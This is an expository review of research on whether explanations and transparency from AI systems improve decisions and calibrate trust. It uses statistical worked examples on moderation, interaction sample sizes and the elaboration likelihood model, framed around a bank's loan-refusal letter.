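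Matschak and colleagues propose safeguards that they did not test. A system could require users to record their own answer before they see the AI's explanation, remind them that the final decision is theirs, and ask them to justify any change of mind. The reminder seems the weakest of the three because people can ignore it, whereas having to write down a justification makes them think of a reason for changing their answer.

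### Whether explanations improve decisions

Two experiments may not be representative. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of experiments from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories, such as loans to approve or refuse. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) Across 7,706 participants, people who got explanations along with the AI's answers performed 0.09 standard deviations better than people who got only the answers (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

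That is a very small improvement. Suppose loan officers get 70% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would raise their average to 70.9%. People who got both answers and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, which would be 5.2 points in this example. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's answers.

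Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated how likely each study's methods were to bias its results. The improvement was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was no longer statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure fell to 0.07, which was also not significant.

The kind of explanation didn't clearly matter. Lists of important features improved performance by 0.11 and similar examples by 0.07, while counterfactuals changed it by −0.02, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. Counterfactuals were arguably poorly suited to this task, because they show an applicant what she could change, which is of little use to an officer who has to decide whether the model is right.

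Together with Atf and Lewis's moderate correlation with trust, this suggests that explanations raise trust more than they improve decisions. The comparison is rough because the two analyses cover different studies and measure different things. An average near zero can also result from explanations that help a lot in one task and do harm in another, and Haag found moderate variation between studies, much of it due to a few unusual results. But a company that sees trust rise after adding explanations to its system has little reason to assume that its users now make better decisions.

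### Measuring whether trust is deserved

A bank could test whether an explanation helps its loan officers by trying it on old cases where the bank already knows who repaid. Suppose an officer judges 100 of these cases, giving her own answer before she sees the model's. She gets 70 right on her own, and the model gets 80 right. The table compares what might happen with no explanation and with two different explanations.

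| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right (80 cases) | 60 | 68 | 68 |
| Follows the model when it is wrong (20 cases) | 8 | 16 | 5 |
| Follows the model in total | 68 | 84 | 73 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 72 | 83 |

With Explanation A, she follows the model in 16 more cases and would probably say that she trusts it more. But she makes the same number of correct decisions as before, because she follows eight more right answers and eight more wrong ones. If the bank counted only how often she follows the model, it would mistake this for a large improvement. Explanation B hardly changes how often she follows the model, yet she makes 11 more correct decisions with it. It is also the only condition in which she does better than the model alone.

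The number of times she changes her mind can mislead too. Suppose she starts out wrong in 25 of the cases where the model is right, and right in 15 of those where it is wrong. With no explanation, she switches to the model's answer in 5 of the 25 and 3 of the 15. Both rates are 20%, so she is no more likely to switch when she should than when she shouldn't, even though five good switches against three bad ones looks like decent judgement. With Explanation A, she makes 13 good switches (52%) and 11 bad ones (73%), which is worse than switching at random. Matschak and colleagues' counts of positive and negative consultations would be more informative if they included the number of opportunities for each.

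These figures measure reliance. To measure trust, the bank could ask her how many of the next 100 cases she expects the model to get right, then compare her answer with the number it does get right. It could also ask her to rate her trust in the model after each case and check whether her ratings are higher when the model is right. In the hiring experiment, average trust was 2.97 out of 5 after accurate scores and 2.53 after wrong ones. An explanation that improved calibration would have widened this 0.44-point gap, but the charts did not widen it.

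None of this works for the applicant, who can't follow or overrule the model. She can only accept the refusal or contest it. Suppose the bank refuses 100 people, and 10 of the refusals rest on mistakes in their files. A good explanation would lead more of those 10 to complain, and fewer of the other 90. If complaints fell equally in both groups, customers would be happier but the 10 mistakes would remain.

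## How transparency can change the link between attitudes toward AI and trust

The refused applicant already has an opinion of AI before she opens the bank's letter. If she finds AI sinister, she will probably trust the bank's model less than a neighbour who finds AI exciting would, even though neither knows anything about this model. A letter explaining the model may bring their views of it closer together by giving them the same facts, or they may read the letter so differently that their views move further apart.

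### Measuring a general attitude toward AI

A general attitude toward AI is a person's overall favourable or unfavourable view of AI, held before encountering a particular system. Trust is more specific, so someone who dislikes AI in general may still trust her satnav. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, argue that "trust in AI" is not one thing, because it varies between systems, people and contexts.

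Schepman and Rodway (2022), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, tested a questionnaire they had developed to measure attitudes toward AI. Twelve of its 20 statements are favourable, such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting", and eight are unfavourable, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". People mark how far they agree with each, and their answers become scores from 1 to 5. Schepman and Rodway reverse the scores for the unfavourable statements, so a high score on either part means a favourable attitude, and someone who scores high on the "negative" part has few worries about AI.

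Keeping the two parts separate matters because many people are both excited and worried. In a survey of 300 people in the UK, Schepman and Rodway found an average of 3.61 on the positive part and 3.14 on the negative part, with a correlation of only 0.48 between them. A single average could give an excited but worried person the same middle score as someone who has hardly thought about AI. Shorter scales can lose this distinction. The AIAS-4, included in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), has four statements, such as "I think AI technology is positive for humanity". None is about risk, so a low score could come from someone who fears AI or someone who expects it to be useless.

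The 300 people also rated 13 statements about companies, such as "Corporations are driven by greed". Those who distrusted corporations more had less favourable attitudes toward AI. Each extra point of distrust on a five-point scale was associated with a score 0.31 points lower on the negative part and 0.13 points lower on the positive part, after allowing for age, personality and other differences. Schepman and Rodway point out that companies and governments make many of the decisions to introduce AI, so it makes sense that people's views of companies would affect their views of AI.

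The questionnaire itself probably creates part of this link, though. One of its unfavourable statements is "Organisations use Artificial Intelligence unethically", and people who distrust corporations are likely to agree with that whatever they think of the technology. Another is that AI systems make many errors, which is close to a question about trust. When GAAIS scores predict trust in a system, this is therefore partly because people give similar answers to similar questions.

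### Moderation and mediation

A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. If the applicant's dislike of AI makes her suspect the bank's motives, and her suspicion lowers her trust in the model, suspicion is a mediator. A moderator changes how strongly two things are linked, or in which direction. If her dislike of AI lowers her trust greatly when the bank explains nothing but only slightly when it explains its scoring, transparency is a moderator.

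Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2026), in *Trust in AI Revisited*, fitted a mediation model to survey ratings of ChatGPT by 97 employees of a Swiss bank. Employees with a greater general propensity to trust such technology also thought better of ChatGPT's purpose (standardised coefficient 0.349), and those who thought better of its purpose trusted it more (0.298). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect link of about 0.10 between general propensity and trust, in addition to a direct link of 0.34.

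Employees' views of ChatGPT's process, including how understandable it was, had almost no link with trust (0.011). The model did not include moderation, so transparency could still have made a difference that the analysis would have missed. For example, employees who understood ChatGPT better might have relied less on their general propensity when deciding whether to trust it. The sample was also small, and the model fitted the data poorly.

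Schilke and Reimann's experiments on disclosing AI use found both mediation and moderation. Disclosure reduced trust by raising doubts about legitimacy, and the size of the loss depended on people's attitudes to technology.

### A formula for moderation

Researchers usually test for moderation by fitting an equation with a product in it:

trust = b0 + b1·A + b2·T + b3·A·T

Here A is how negative a person's attitude toward AI is. Researchers "centre" it by subtracting the sample's average, so someone with an average attitude has an A of 0 and someone more negative than average has a positive A. GAAIS scores run in the opposite direction, so researchers would have to reverse them first. T is 0 for people who saw the low-transparency version of a system and 1 for those who saw the high-transparency version.

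When transparency is low, T is 0, so the last two terms are zero and each extra point of negative attitude changes trust by b1. When transparency is high, each extra point changes trust by b1 + b3. So b3, called the interaction, measures how much transparency changes the link between attitude and trust. For someone with an average attitude, moving from low to high transparency changes trust by b2.

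As an example with invented numbers, let b0 = 4.0, b1 = −0.5, b2 = 0.2 and b3 = 0.3, with trust measured from 1 to 7. Without transparency, a sceptic with A = 2 has a trust score of 4.0 − (0.5 × 2) = 3.0. Transparency raises it by 0.2 + (0.3 × 2) = 0.8. For an enthusiast with A = −2, transparency lowers trust by 0.4, because 0.2 − (0.3 × 2) = −0.4.

| | Trust with low transparency | Trust with high transparency | Change |
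|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic (A = 2) | 3.0 | 3.8 | +0.8 |
| Average attitude (A = 0) | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.2 |
| Enthusiast (A = −2) | 5.0 | 4.6 | −0.4 |

The gap between the sceptic and the enthusiast shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.8. Average trust rises by only 0.2, which hides both changes.

The interaction alone doesn't show whose trust changed. If b2 were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the sceptic would rise from 3.0 to 4.2 and the enthusiast would stay at 5.0. If b2 were −0.6, the sceptic would stay at 3.0 and the enthusiast would fall from 5.0 to 3.8. The gap shrinks to 0.8 in both cases, as it did when b2 was 0.2. A weaker link between attitude and trust can therefore mean that sceptics trust more, enthusiasts trust less, or both, and readers can't tell which if a study reports only b3.

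A weaker link doesn't show that trust has become better calibrated either. If the system deserves a trust level of about 4.2, both people in the table have moved closer to the right level. If it is a poor system that deserves 3.0, the sceptic's original level of trust was right, and transparency has led her to trust the system too much.

### Why information might displace a general attitude

People with no information about a particular AI system can judge it by little except what they think of AI in general. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposes that these beliefs matter less as information about the system becomes noticeable.

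An invented example shows how transparency could weaken the link between attitudes toward AI and trust. Two loan officers are about to start using their bank's model. The sceptic expects it to be right about 60 of every 100 applicants, and the enthusiast expects 90. Each gives her expectation as much weight as 20 real cases. The bank then shows them 80 past cases, of which the model got 64 right. The sceptic adds 12 correct out of her imagined 20 to the 64 out of 80, so she now expects 76 out of 100. The enthusiast adds 18 to the 64 and expects 82. Their expectations are now 6 points apart instead of 30, although neither has changed her mind about AI in general.

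This relies on both officers believing the bank. The sceptic may suspect that it chose the 80 cases to make the model look good, and give them only as much weight as 5 cases of her own. Her estimate is then 16 out of 25, or 64%, which is still 18 points below her colleague's. Such suspicion is a practical concern because, as Schepman and Rodway found, people with more negative attitudes toward AI also tend to distrust companies more. Their distrust may be justified if any company could make the same statement.

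The Air Force paper allows for this too, and it also proposes that general beliefs affect how people process information about a system. Under the first idea, the link between attitude and trust would weaken, while under the second it could stay the same or even strengthen, so the two lead to different predictions about b3. The paper doesn't test either idea.

Information also can't displace people's existing attitudes if they don't read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes two studies in which many participants spent very little time on an AI system's explanations, especially when its suggestion matched what they already thought. Participants with experience of AI were especially sceptical and unwilling to change their minds, while those without prior knowledge of AI were easily swayed, even giving up a correct answer for a misleading suggestion. People whose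 minds are made up may therefore be the least likely to read an explanation carefully.

### When safeguards fail to change minds

Two survey experiments in Belgium suggest that prior attitudes can be hard to change. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest asked 891 people in one experiment and 597 in the other about three government uses of AI: spotting damaged roads, choosing which tax returns to inspect, and tracking crowds through their mobile phones. Everyone read a description of the projects and was told that independent experts had raised questions about privacy. Some also read about safeguards, such as lawyers supervising the projects, civil servants checking the AI's outputs, or extra checks for discrimination.

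The safeguards made little difference to trust. People's existing attitudes and perceptions predicted it far better, and those who worried about privacy consistently trusted the projects less. One participant discounted reassuring statements, calling privacy "the magic word government uses when it suits them".

These results count against the idea that information displaces attitudes, but they don't rule it out. Opposite effects on sceptics and enthusiasts could have cancelled out. Kleizen and colleagues report how well attitudes predicted trust overall, which corresponds to b1, but not whether that link was weaker among people who had read about the safeguards. The statements were also promises about future conduct, and a record of how often the tax system had wrongly flagged people might have changed trust more, in either direction.

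### When disclosure makes attitudes matter more

Most experiments instead test whether people's attitudes change the effect of transparency on their trust. This is mathematically the same question, because b3 is also the amount by which the effect of transparency changes with each one-point increase in attitude score.

Schilke and Reimann's result goes the opposite way from the worked example. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. People with favourable attitudes to technology lost less trust than others, so disclosure must have widened the gap in trust between the two groups. In the formula, b3 is then negative, and attitude predicts trust more strongly after disclosure than before.

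A client who believes that a person drew her logo has no reason to let her opinion of AI affect what she thinks of the designer, but that opinion becomes relevant once she learns that a program drew it. She learns very little from the disclosure about how good the AI is, so she has little basis for correcting her opinion. Seeing the AI's track record might well reduce the influence of that opinion, but the experiments on disclosure did not test this.

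*The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (Lim and Schmälzle, 2023) tested this kind of disclosure with messages warning young people against vaping. An AI model wrote 15 messages, and the other 15 were tweets by people. In the first study, 142 people aged 18 to 24 rated how effective the messages were, and about half saw accurate labels showing which came from AI. Without labels, the AI's messages scored 4.31 out of 5 and the tweets 4.18. With labels, the scores were 4.23 and 4.21, so the difference almost disappeared.

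Their second study examined whether this depended on people's negative attitudes toward AI. It did when people rated the messages, but not significantly when they selected them. But rating a message as effective isn't the same as trusting its author, and the participants had little at stake.

*Exploring How Brand Use of Artificial Intelligence Influences Consumer Perceptions* (Pierre, 2025) comes closer to testing whether transparency changes the link between attitudes toward AI and trust. In an experiment with 248 people, a fictional car brand was very open about its use of AI, slightly open, or silent. Openness improved people's attitude to the brand on average. It also "negatively moderated" the effect of scores on the negative subscale of the GAAIS, meaning that the interaction coefficient, b3, was negative.

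The meaning of the negative b3 depends on how the scale is scored. If high scores mean few worries, as in the published scale, people with high scores should like the brand more, and a negative b3 weakens that link. If high scores mean many worries, high scorers should like the brand less, and a negative b3 strengthens the link. Pierre warns brands against triggering resistance among people who already dislike AI, which fits the second reading better. In an earlier survey of 470 consumers, Pierre also found that negative attitudes had their effect through suspicion that brands were being manipulative. Suspicious people may well see a brand's openness as another sales technique.

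### When attitudes make no detectable difference

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) found that detailed explanations slightly reduced students' sense of autonomy, and that this effect was similar whatever their general attitudes toward AI. They asked 557 students to imagine making business decisions, such as hiring someone or choosing a supplier, with a recommendation from an AI system. Half got a brief recommendation, and half also got six to eight bullet points of reasoning. Those who got the reasoning reported slightly less autonomy (3.73 out of 5, against 3.84), which was measured by agreement with statements such as "I would feel this decision is MY decision".

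Autonomy and trust are different and can change in opposite directions. For example, a student who finds the AI's reasons convincing may trust it more but feel that the decision is less her own. The study also measured attitudes with a single question, answered on a scale from negative to positive, which can't measure excitement and worry separately.

The study could also easily have missed a real difference in how the explanations affected students with a positive attitude toward AI, about 55% of the total, and the rest. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a margin of error of about 0.19 points on any such difference, which is larger than the 0.11-point average effect of the explanations. The explanations could have had no effect on one group and twice the average effect on the other, and the study might not have detected it.

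*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) did find a difference between users, though it measured how often they used AI rather than what they thought of it. The study tested explanations that a language model wrote for charts about AI systems' outputs. The explanations raised perceived trust more among people who often used AI in everyday life and among people with more education. If frequent users also like AI more, the explanations may have increased trust most among people whose trust was already high. But frequent use is a poor measure of attitude, since an employee may use AI every day because her manager insists on it. The tests were also exploratory, although the result for frequent users remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

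### Why interactions usually need larger samples

The effect of transparency is a difference between two averages. An interaction is a difference between two such effects, for example the effect on sceptics and the effect on enthusiasts. If the two groups are the same size, each effect is estimated from only half the sample, which makes it less certain, and subtracting one from the other combines their uncertainties. The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect.

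Interactions also tend to be smaller than main effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, supposes that an interaction will be about half the size of the main effect. Because its standard error is also twice as large, the interaction is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up the difference takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

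An ordinary study with enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of transparency has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. If it does find one, the estimated interaction will be at least 2.8 times its true size, because a smaller estimate would not have been statistically significant.

The number 16 does not always apply, however. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* stresses that the required sample size depends on the shape of the interaction. The moderator may reduce, remove or reverse an effect. The table illustrates this with invented effects that average +0.2 in every case. It assumes equal numbers of sceptics and enthusiasts and a standard deviation of 1 point within each group. Detecting the average effect would take about 780 people.

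| Effect of transparency on sceptics | Effect on enthusiasts | People needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | +0.15 | about 12,500 |
| +0.40 | 0 | about 780 |
| +0.80 | −0.40 | about 90 |

The last row uses the numbers from the worked example, where the interaction is easier to detect than the average effect. If transparency raised sceptics' trust and lowered enthusiasts' trust by that much, studies of ordinary size should be large enough to detect it. A milder difference, in which everyone's trust rises but sceptics' trust rises slightly more, could go unnoticed for a long time.

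But the last row also assumes that everyone is either an extreme sceptic or an extreme enthusiast. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a page from a psychology research unit in Cambridge, argues that interactions are often no harder to detect than main effects. It also cites McClelland and Judd's distinction between experiments, which can put people in extreme conditions, and field studies, which have to take people as they are. Studying attitudes toward AI is more like a field study, because most people are somewhere in the middle. On the negative part of the GAAIS, the standard deviation was 0.71 points in the survey of 300 people, compared with 2 points if everyone were at one extreme or the other. With the survey's spread of attitudes, detecting the same interaction would take about 690 people instead of 90.

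Researchers can also go wrong by testing each group separately. Margondai and colleagues report that explanations significantly reduced autonomy among men (by 0.137, p = 0.035) but not among women (by 0.063, p = 0.40), and conclude that men were affected twice as much. Supporting that conclusion requires testing the difference between the two effects. The difference is 0.074, with a standard error of about 0.10 (calculated from the published figures), so it could easily be due to chance. Researchers who found a significant effect of transparency among sceptics but not among enthusiasts would also need to test the difference.

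### Why measured attitudes limit causal claims

Experimenters can randomly assign who sees an explanation, but they can't randomly assign people's attitudes toward AI. If explanations raise trust among sceptics but not among enthusiasts, the explanations caused the rise among sceptics. The sceptics' attitude may not be why they responded differently, though, because they also differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

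Schepman and Rodway found that older people, extraverts and people with less computer expertise had less favourable attitudes on both parts of the scale. The effect of computer expertise could easily be mistaken for an effect of attitudes, because digital skills changed how people responded to technical explanations in Kroeger and colleagues' experiment. An experiment might therefore find that technical explanations work poorly on sceptics because many of them can't follow the explanations. The bank would then try to win them over when it should have written more clearly.

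Researchers can reduce this problem by also measuring expertise and including its interaction with transparency in the statistical model. Without that interaction, the model allows for people with more expertise trusting the system more or less overall, but not for their responding differently to explanations. The same applies to issue involvement, which is how much the decision matters to the person. Even then, an unmeasured difference between people may explain the result.

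The limits of the trust scale can also produce an apparent interaction where none exists. If a good explanation would raise both a sceptic's and an enthusiast's trust by one point on a 7-point scale, a sceptic who starts at 3 can report the full increase, but an enthusiast who starts at 6.5 can report only half a point. The results will then show the sceptic gaining twice as much. Researchers can check for this by counting how many participants were near the top of the scale before they got any explanation.

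A more direct approach is to change people's attitudes experimentally, for example by randomly assigning them to read about AI's successes or its failures before they encounter the system. The articles would have to be about other systems, so that they changed people's general attitude without giving them information about this one. If the explanation then narrowed the gap in trust between the two groups, existing differences in age or expertise could not easily account for it. But one article is unlikely to change an attitude as much as years of experience would, and a smaller change would make the interaction between attitude and explanation even harder to detect.

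## Why transparency may matter more when the issue matters to the user

Many participants in experiments on trust in AI have nothing at stake, because they only imagine a tax inspection or a sales forecast and then rate their trust. An applicant who has been refused a loan needs the money, so she has a good reason to read the bank's letter closely. If she does, the letter may affect her trust in the bank's model more than her general opinion of AI does.

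"User involvement" can mean having a personal stake in the issue, operating the system, or taking part in its design. The applicant has a stake, but she doesn't operate the bank's model and had no say in its design. The loan officer operates it, and may lose little if the model is wrong about a stranger. The security analysts who voted on what Atlas should show about their colleagues helped design it. A study that reports an effect of "involvement" could be about any of these people. Psychologists have studied the personal stake for decades, and one of their names for it is issue involvement, meaning how much an issue affects or concerns someone personally.

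### Two routes to persuasion

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model to explain why a message's arguments sometimes decide whether it persuades people and sometimes hardly matter. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments. In the model, people who are willing and able to do this take the central route, where they weigh the evidence and agree if they find it convincing. People who are unwilling or unable take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as the speaker's credentials or the length of the message.

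People are more willing to weigh arguments when the issue affects them personally. Weighing arguments is hard work, and nobody has time to do it for every message they receive, so it makes sense to save the effort for these issues.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this on 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The students listened to a recording arguing that everyone should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Half had read that the university was considering changes for the following year, which would affect them, and half that the changes would come in ten years. Some heard strong arguments, such as evidence that these exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. Others heard weak ones, such as the story of a friend of the author's who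 had taken the exam and now had a prestigious job. The researchers told students that the recording was based on a report by either a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school.

The table gives the students' average attitude toward the exam. The scores are standardised, so zero is about the average for everyone and a positive score means a more favourable attitude.

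| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, from the commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, from the school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, from the commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, from the school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Among students whom the exam would affect, strong arguments scored about 1.1 points higher than weak ones, while the commission scored only 0.1 points higher than the school class. Among the other students, the difference was 0.3 points for the arguments and 0.7 for the source. Having a stake in the exam therefore increased the influence of the arguments and reduced that of the source, although the reduction was only just statistically significant.

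Students with a stake in the issue remembered no more of the arguments than the others did, but they seem to have judged them more carefully. A researcher who only tested what loan applicants remembered from a letter could therefore miss the effect.

Later work extended the pattern to advertising. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found that the quality of an advert's arguments mattered more to students who were highly involved with the product, while a celebrity endorser mattered more to those who were not. How a message is presented can also be a cue. In *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects*, people judged a conversation in which one speaker was more visible than the other. Those with a stake in the issue weighed the arguments whichever speaker stood out, while the rest made quick, superficial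 judgements.

Chaiken (1980) found that people with a stake in the issue changed their minds more after six arguments than after two, while people without one were swayed by how likeable the speaker was. Petty and colleagues object that people can notice how many arguments a speaker has without thinking about any of them, so the number alone may have persuaded them. A long disclosure about an AI system could likewise impress people by its length.

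### When involvement makes people harder to persuade

The reason people care about an issue also matters. *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) combined 38 studies and distinguished three kinds of involvement. A loan applicant has outcome-relevant involvement because the issue affects something she is trying to achieve. If she also believes that no machine should judge a person's character, she has value-relevant involvement. A loan officer who expects colleagues to judge him by his opinion of the model has impression-relevant involvement.

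The table shows how much more persuaded highly involved people were than less involved people, in standard deviations. A negative number means that the highly involved people were less persuaded.

| Kind of involvement | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-relevant | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| Value-relevant | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Impression-relevant | −0.17 | −0.17 |

Only the first row fits the elaboration likelihood model. When an issue touched people's values, they resisted even strong arguments, though less than they resisted weak ones.

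The first row is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on studies by Petty, Cacioppo and others whom Johnson and Eagly label, for convenience, the "Ohio State" researchers. In other researchers' studies, the average effect of involvement did not differ clearly from zero with either strong or weak arguments. Johnson and Eagly could not find out why, but they suggest that the Ohio State researchers may have made the issues feel more pressing, or may have been less inclined to publish weak results.

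People's existing beliefs might be part of the answer. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, argues that a stake in the outcome makes people weigh arguments fairly only if they have few organised beliefs about the topic. Its two experiments gave this some support. Students in the Missouri experiment had probably given little thought to comprehensive exams, whereas most loan applicants have heard a lot about AI, even if they know nothing about the bank's model.

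Petty and colleagues classed arguments as strong if they had produced mainly favourable thoughts in an earlier test, and none of this research uses "strong" to mean "true". *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* criticises such studies for mixing an argument's strength with its valence, which is roughly whether it points to something good or bad. A disclosure about AI can easily give strong evidence of something bad. For instance, an audit may show that the bank's model is often wrong, and an applicant who weighs that evidence carefully should trust the model less.

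### What the theory predicts for AI

A disclosure contains both evidence and cues. The bank's letter might give an error rate, the main reasons for the refusal and an address for complaints, but it also contains cues such as its length, its tone and perhaps a certifier's logo. The transparency signals that Park and Yoon tested could work largely as cues, since people can notice that a company is being open without studying what it discloses. The faulty charts in Hunsicker and colleagues' hiring experiment may also have worked as cues.

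A general attitude toward AI can work like a cue. Someone with little at stake will probably skim the letter and rely on that attitude, so a sceptic's and an enthusiast's levels of trust will remain about as far apart as before. If both need a loan, they are more likely to read the letter carefully, and good evidence about this particular model should then bring their levels of trust closer together.

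A poor disclosure could have the opposite effect. Suppose the letter contains only a paragraph about the bank's commitment to fairness. An applicant who skims it may be mildly reassured, while one who studies it will notice that it gives no error rate. Her existing view of AI may affect how she explains the omission. A sceptic might conclude that the bank is hiding something, while an enthusiast might assume that the error rate is missing because a lawyer wrote the letter.

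Even a good disclosure may fail to build trust if the issue involves deeply held values. Someone who objects to any machine deciding who gets a loan will not care much whether it is wrong 5% or 15% of the time. A disclosure that makes the machine's part in the decision clearer may even strengthen her objection.

People can want to understand an explanation and still be unable to. An applicant who can't follow a SHAP chart may study it for an hour and then decide whether to trust the system based on its logo.

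The theory also assumes that people with a stake want to reach the right answer, but a refused loan applicant may want the bank to be wrong. The Missouri students had a similar motive, since most of them opposed the exam proposed in the recording, yet strong arguments still persuaded those whom the exam would affect. That result may not extend to the applicant, because the exam was only a proposal and she has already been refused.

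### A worked example

The prediction is a three-way interaction, in which a user's personal stake in the issue changes how much transparency weakens the link between attitude and trust.

Suppose that when a system discloses little, each extra point of negative attitude toward AI lowers trust by 0.50 points, whether or not the user has a stake. A fuller disclosure changes this slope as follows (the numbers are invented):

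| | Slope with low transparency | Slope with high transparency | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little at stake | −0.50 | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| A lot at stake | −0.50 | −0.10 | +0.40 |

The three-way interaction is the difference between the two changes, 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. If a sceptic and an enthusiast have attitudes four points apart, disclosure reduces the gap in their trust from 2.0 points to 1.8 when they have little at stake, or to 0.4 when they have a lot at stake.

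The earlier formula for moderation needs four more terms to express this. With I standing for involvement (0 for low, 1 for high), it becomes:

trust = b0 + b1·A + b2·T + b3·A·T + b4·I + b5·A·I + b6·T·I + b7·A·T·I

Collecting the terms that contain A gives the slope of trust on negative attitude:

slope = b1 + b3·T + b5·I + b7·T·I

In the example, b1 is −0.50, b3 is 0.05, b5 is 0 and b7 is 0.35. When transparency and involvement are both high, the slope is −0.50 + 0.05 + 0 + 0.35 = −0.10, as in the table.

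Setting b5 to zero assumes that having a stake doesn't by itself change how much people rely on their attitude toward AI, but it might. For example, someone who badly needs a loan and knows nothing about the model could rely more on her dislike of AI than someone casually filling in a survey.

The sign of b7 depends on how good the disclosure is. Suppose an empty letter steepens the slope from −0.50 to −0.70 for people with a lot at stake, and has the same slight effect on everyone else as the good letter. The interaction is then −0.20 − 0.05 = −0.25. If a study used equal numbers of good and empty letters without distinguishing them, the average change among people with a lot at stake would be only +0.10, and the interaction would be 0.05. The researchers would probably conclude that a personal stake makes no difference, even though it had a large effect in each direction. Johnson and Eagly's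 average for outcome-relevant involvement was similarly close to zero, at 0.02, until they separated strong arguments from weak ones.

### Do people with more at stake want more explanation?

The prediction depends on people with a stake paying more attention to what a company discloses. There is some evidence that they at least want more disclosure. In *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues (2025) asked 215 people in Germany to read about three AI systems and rate, from 0 to 10, how important it was to understand each one's decisions. The average was 7.56 for a system that set the price of car insurance, 7.31 for one that checked skin for cancer and 6.20 for one that chose posts for a social media feed. The insurance and skin cancer ratings were both significantly higher than the social media rating, but did not differ significantly from each other.

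Liebherr and colleagues use the elaboration likelihood model to explain the result. They argue that high stakes put people on the "central route", where they think carefully about information and so look for thorough explanations. But they did not measure how much the participants had at stake. They assumed that health and insurance mattered more to people than social media, after asking three ordinary readers to check the scenarios. Someone who has no car but spends hours a day on social media might well have the opposite priorities. The systems also differed in other ways, and few participants had used any of them. The study did not measure trust or give anyone an explanation to read.

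In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) varied the stakes within the same kind of decision. They showed 84 people several versions of decisions such as allocating vaccines or hiring staff. Participants thought it more important for the AI to be explainable when the stakes were higher, and also when it was allocating something scarce. The two effects were independent, and a loan decision can involve both high stakes and scarcity.

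In other studies in the same paper, people had to choose between an AI system they could understand and a more accurate one. They tended to prefer accuracy, especially when stakes were high and resources scarce. If applicants feel the same way, the bank's error rate may matter more to them than a list of features. A personal stake would then be a reason to want sociotechnical transparency in particular, since an error rate has to come from outside the model. However, the participants were giving opinions about how AI should work in general, and were not themselves waiting for a vaccine or a job.

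A person's need for transparency can differ from how transparent she finds a system. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach developed a questionnaire for each in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (2026), using three studies with 191, 23 and 73 people. TechTra-N measures the need and TechTra-P measures the perception. They define transparency as users having the information they want about a technology, especially what it is doing, how it gets its results and why.

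Comparing people's ratings of a system's transparency with their need for transparency shows whether the system offers too little or too much. Suppose an applicant and a survey participant read the same letter and both rate its transparency at 4 out of 7. If the applicant's need is 6 and the participant's is 3, the letter's transparency is two points too low for the applicant and one point higher than the participant needs.

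Researchers could also use the scales to check that an experiment worked. Giving people a stake in the issue should raise their need for transparency, and a fuller disclosure should raise the transparency they perceive. If having a stake did not raise that need, the experiment would be a poor test of the theory.

Neither scale measures whether users understand the system. Hein and colleagues point out that people who don't understand a technology may not feel that anything is missing. The applicant could give the bank's letter the highest score and still not know about a mistake in her file.

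### Varying stakes and transparency together

Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, varied the stakes and whether people got explanations in an experiment with 1,921 participants in 20 countries. Participants read 12 scenarios. Six had low stakes, such as an app that recommends restaurants or music, and six had high stakes, such as software that helps courts or employers make decisions. One group got explanations only in the low-stakes scenarios, and the other only in the high-stakes ones. Participants then rated how likely they were to trust each system regularly and to recommend it.

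Participants trusted the systems less when the stakes were high, but explanations had no overall effect on trust. The only sign of an effect was in low-stakes scenarios, where people who knew more about statistics trusted a system less if it came without an explanation. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the elaboration likelihood model, under which explanations should matter most when stakes are high.

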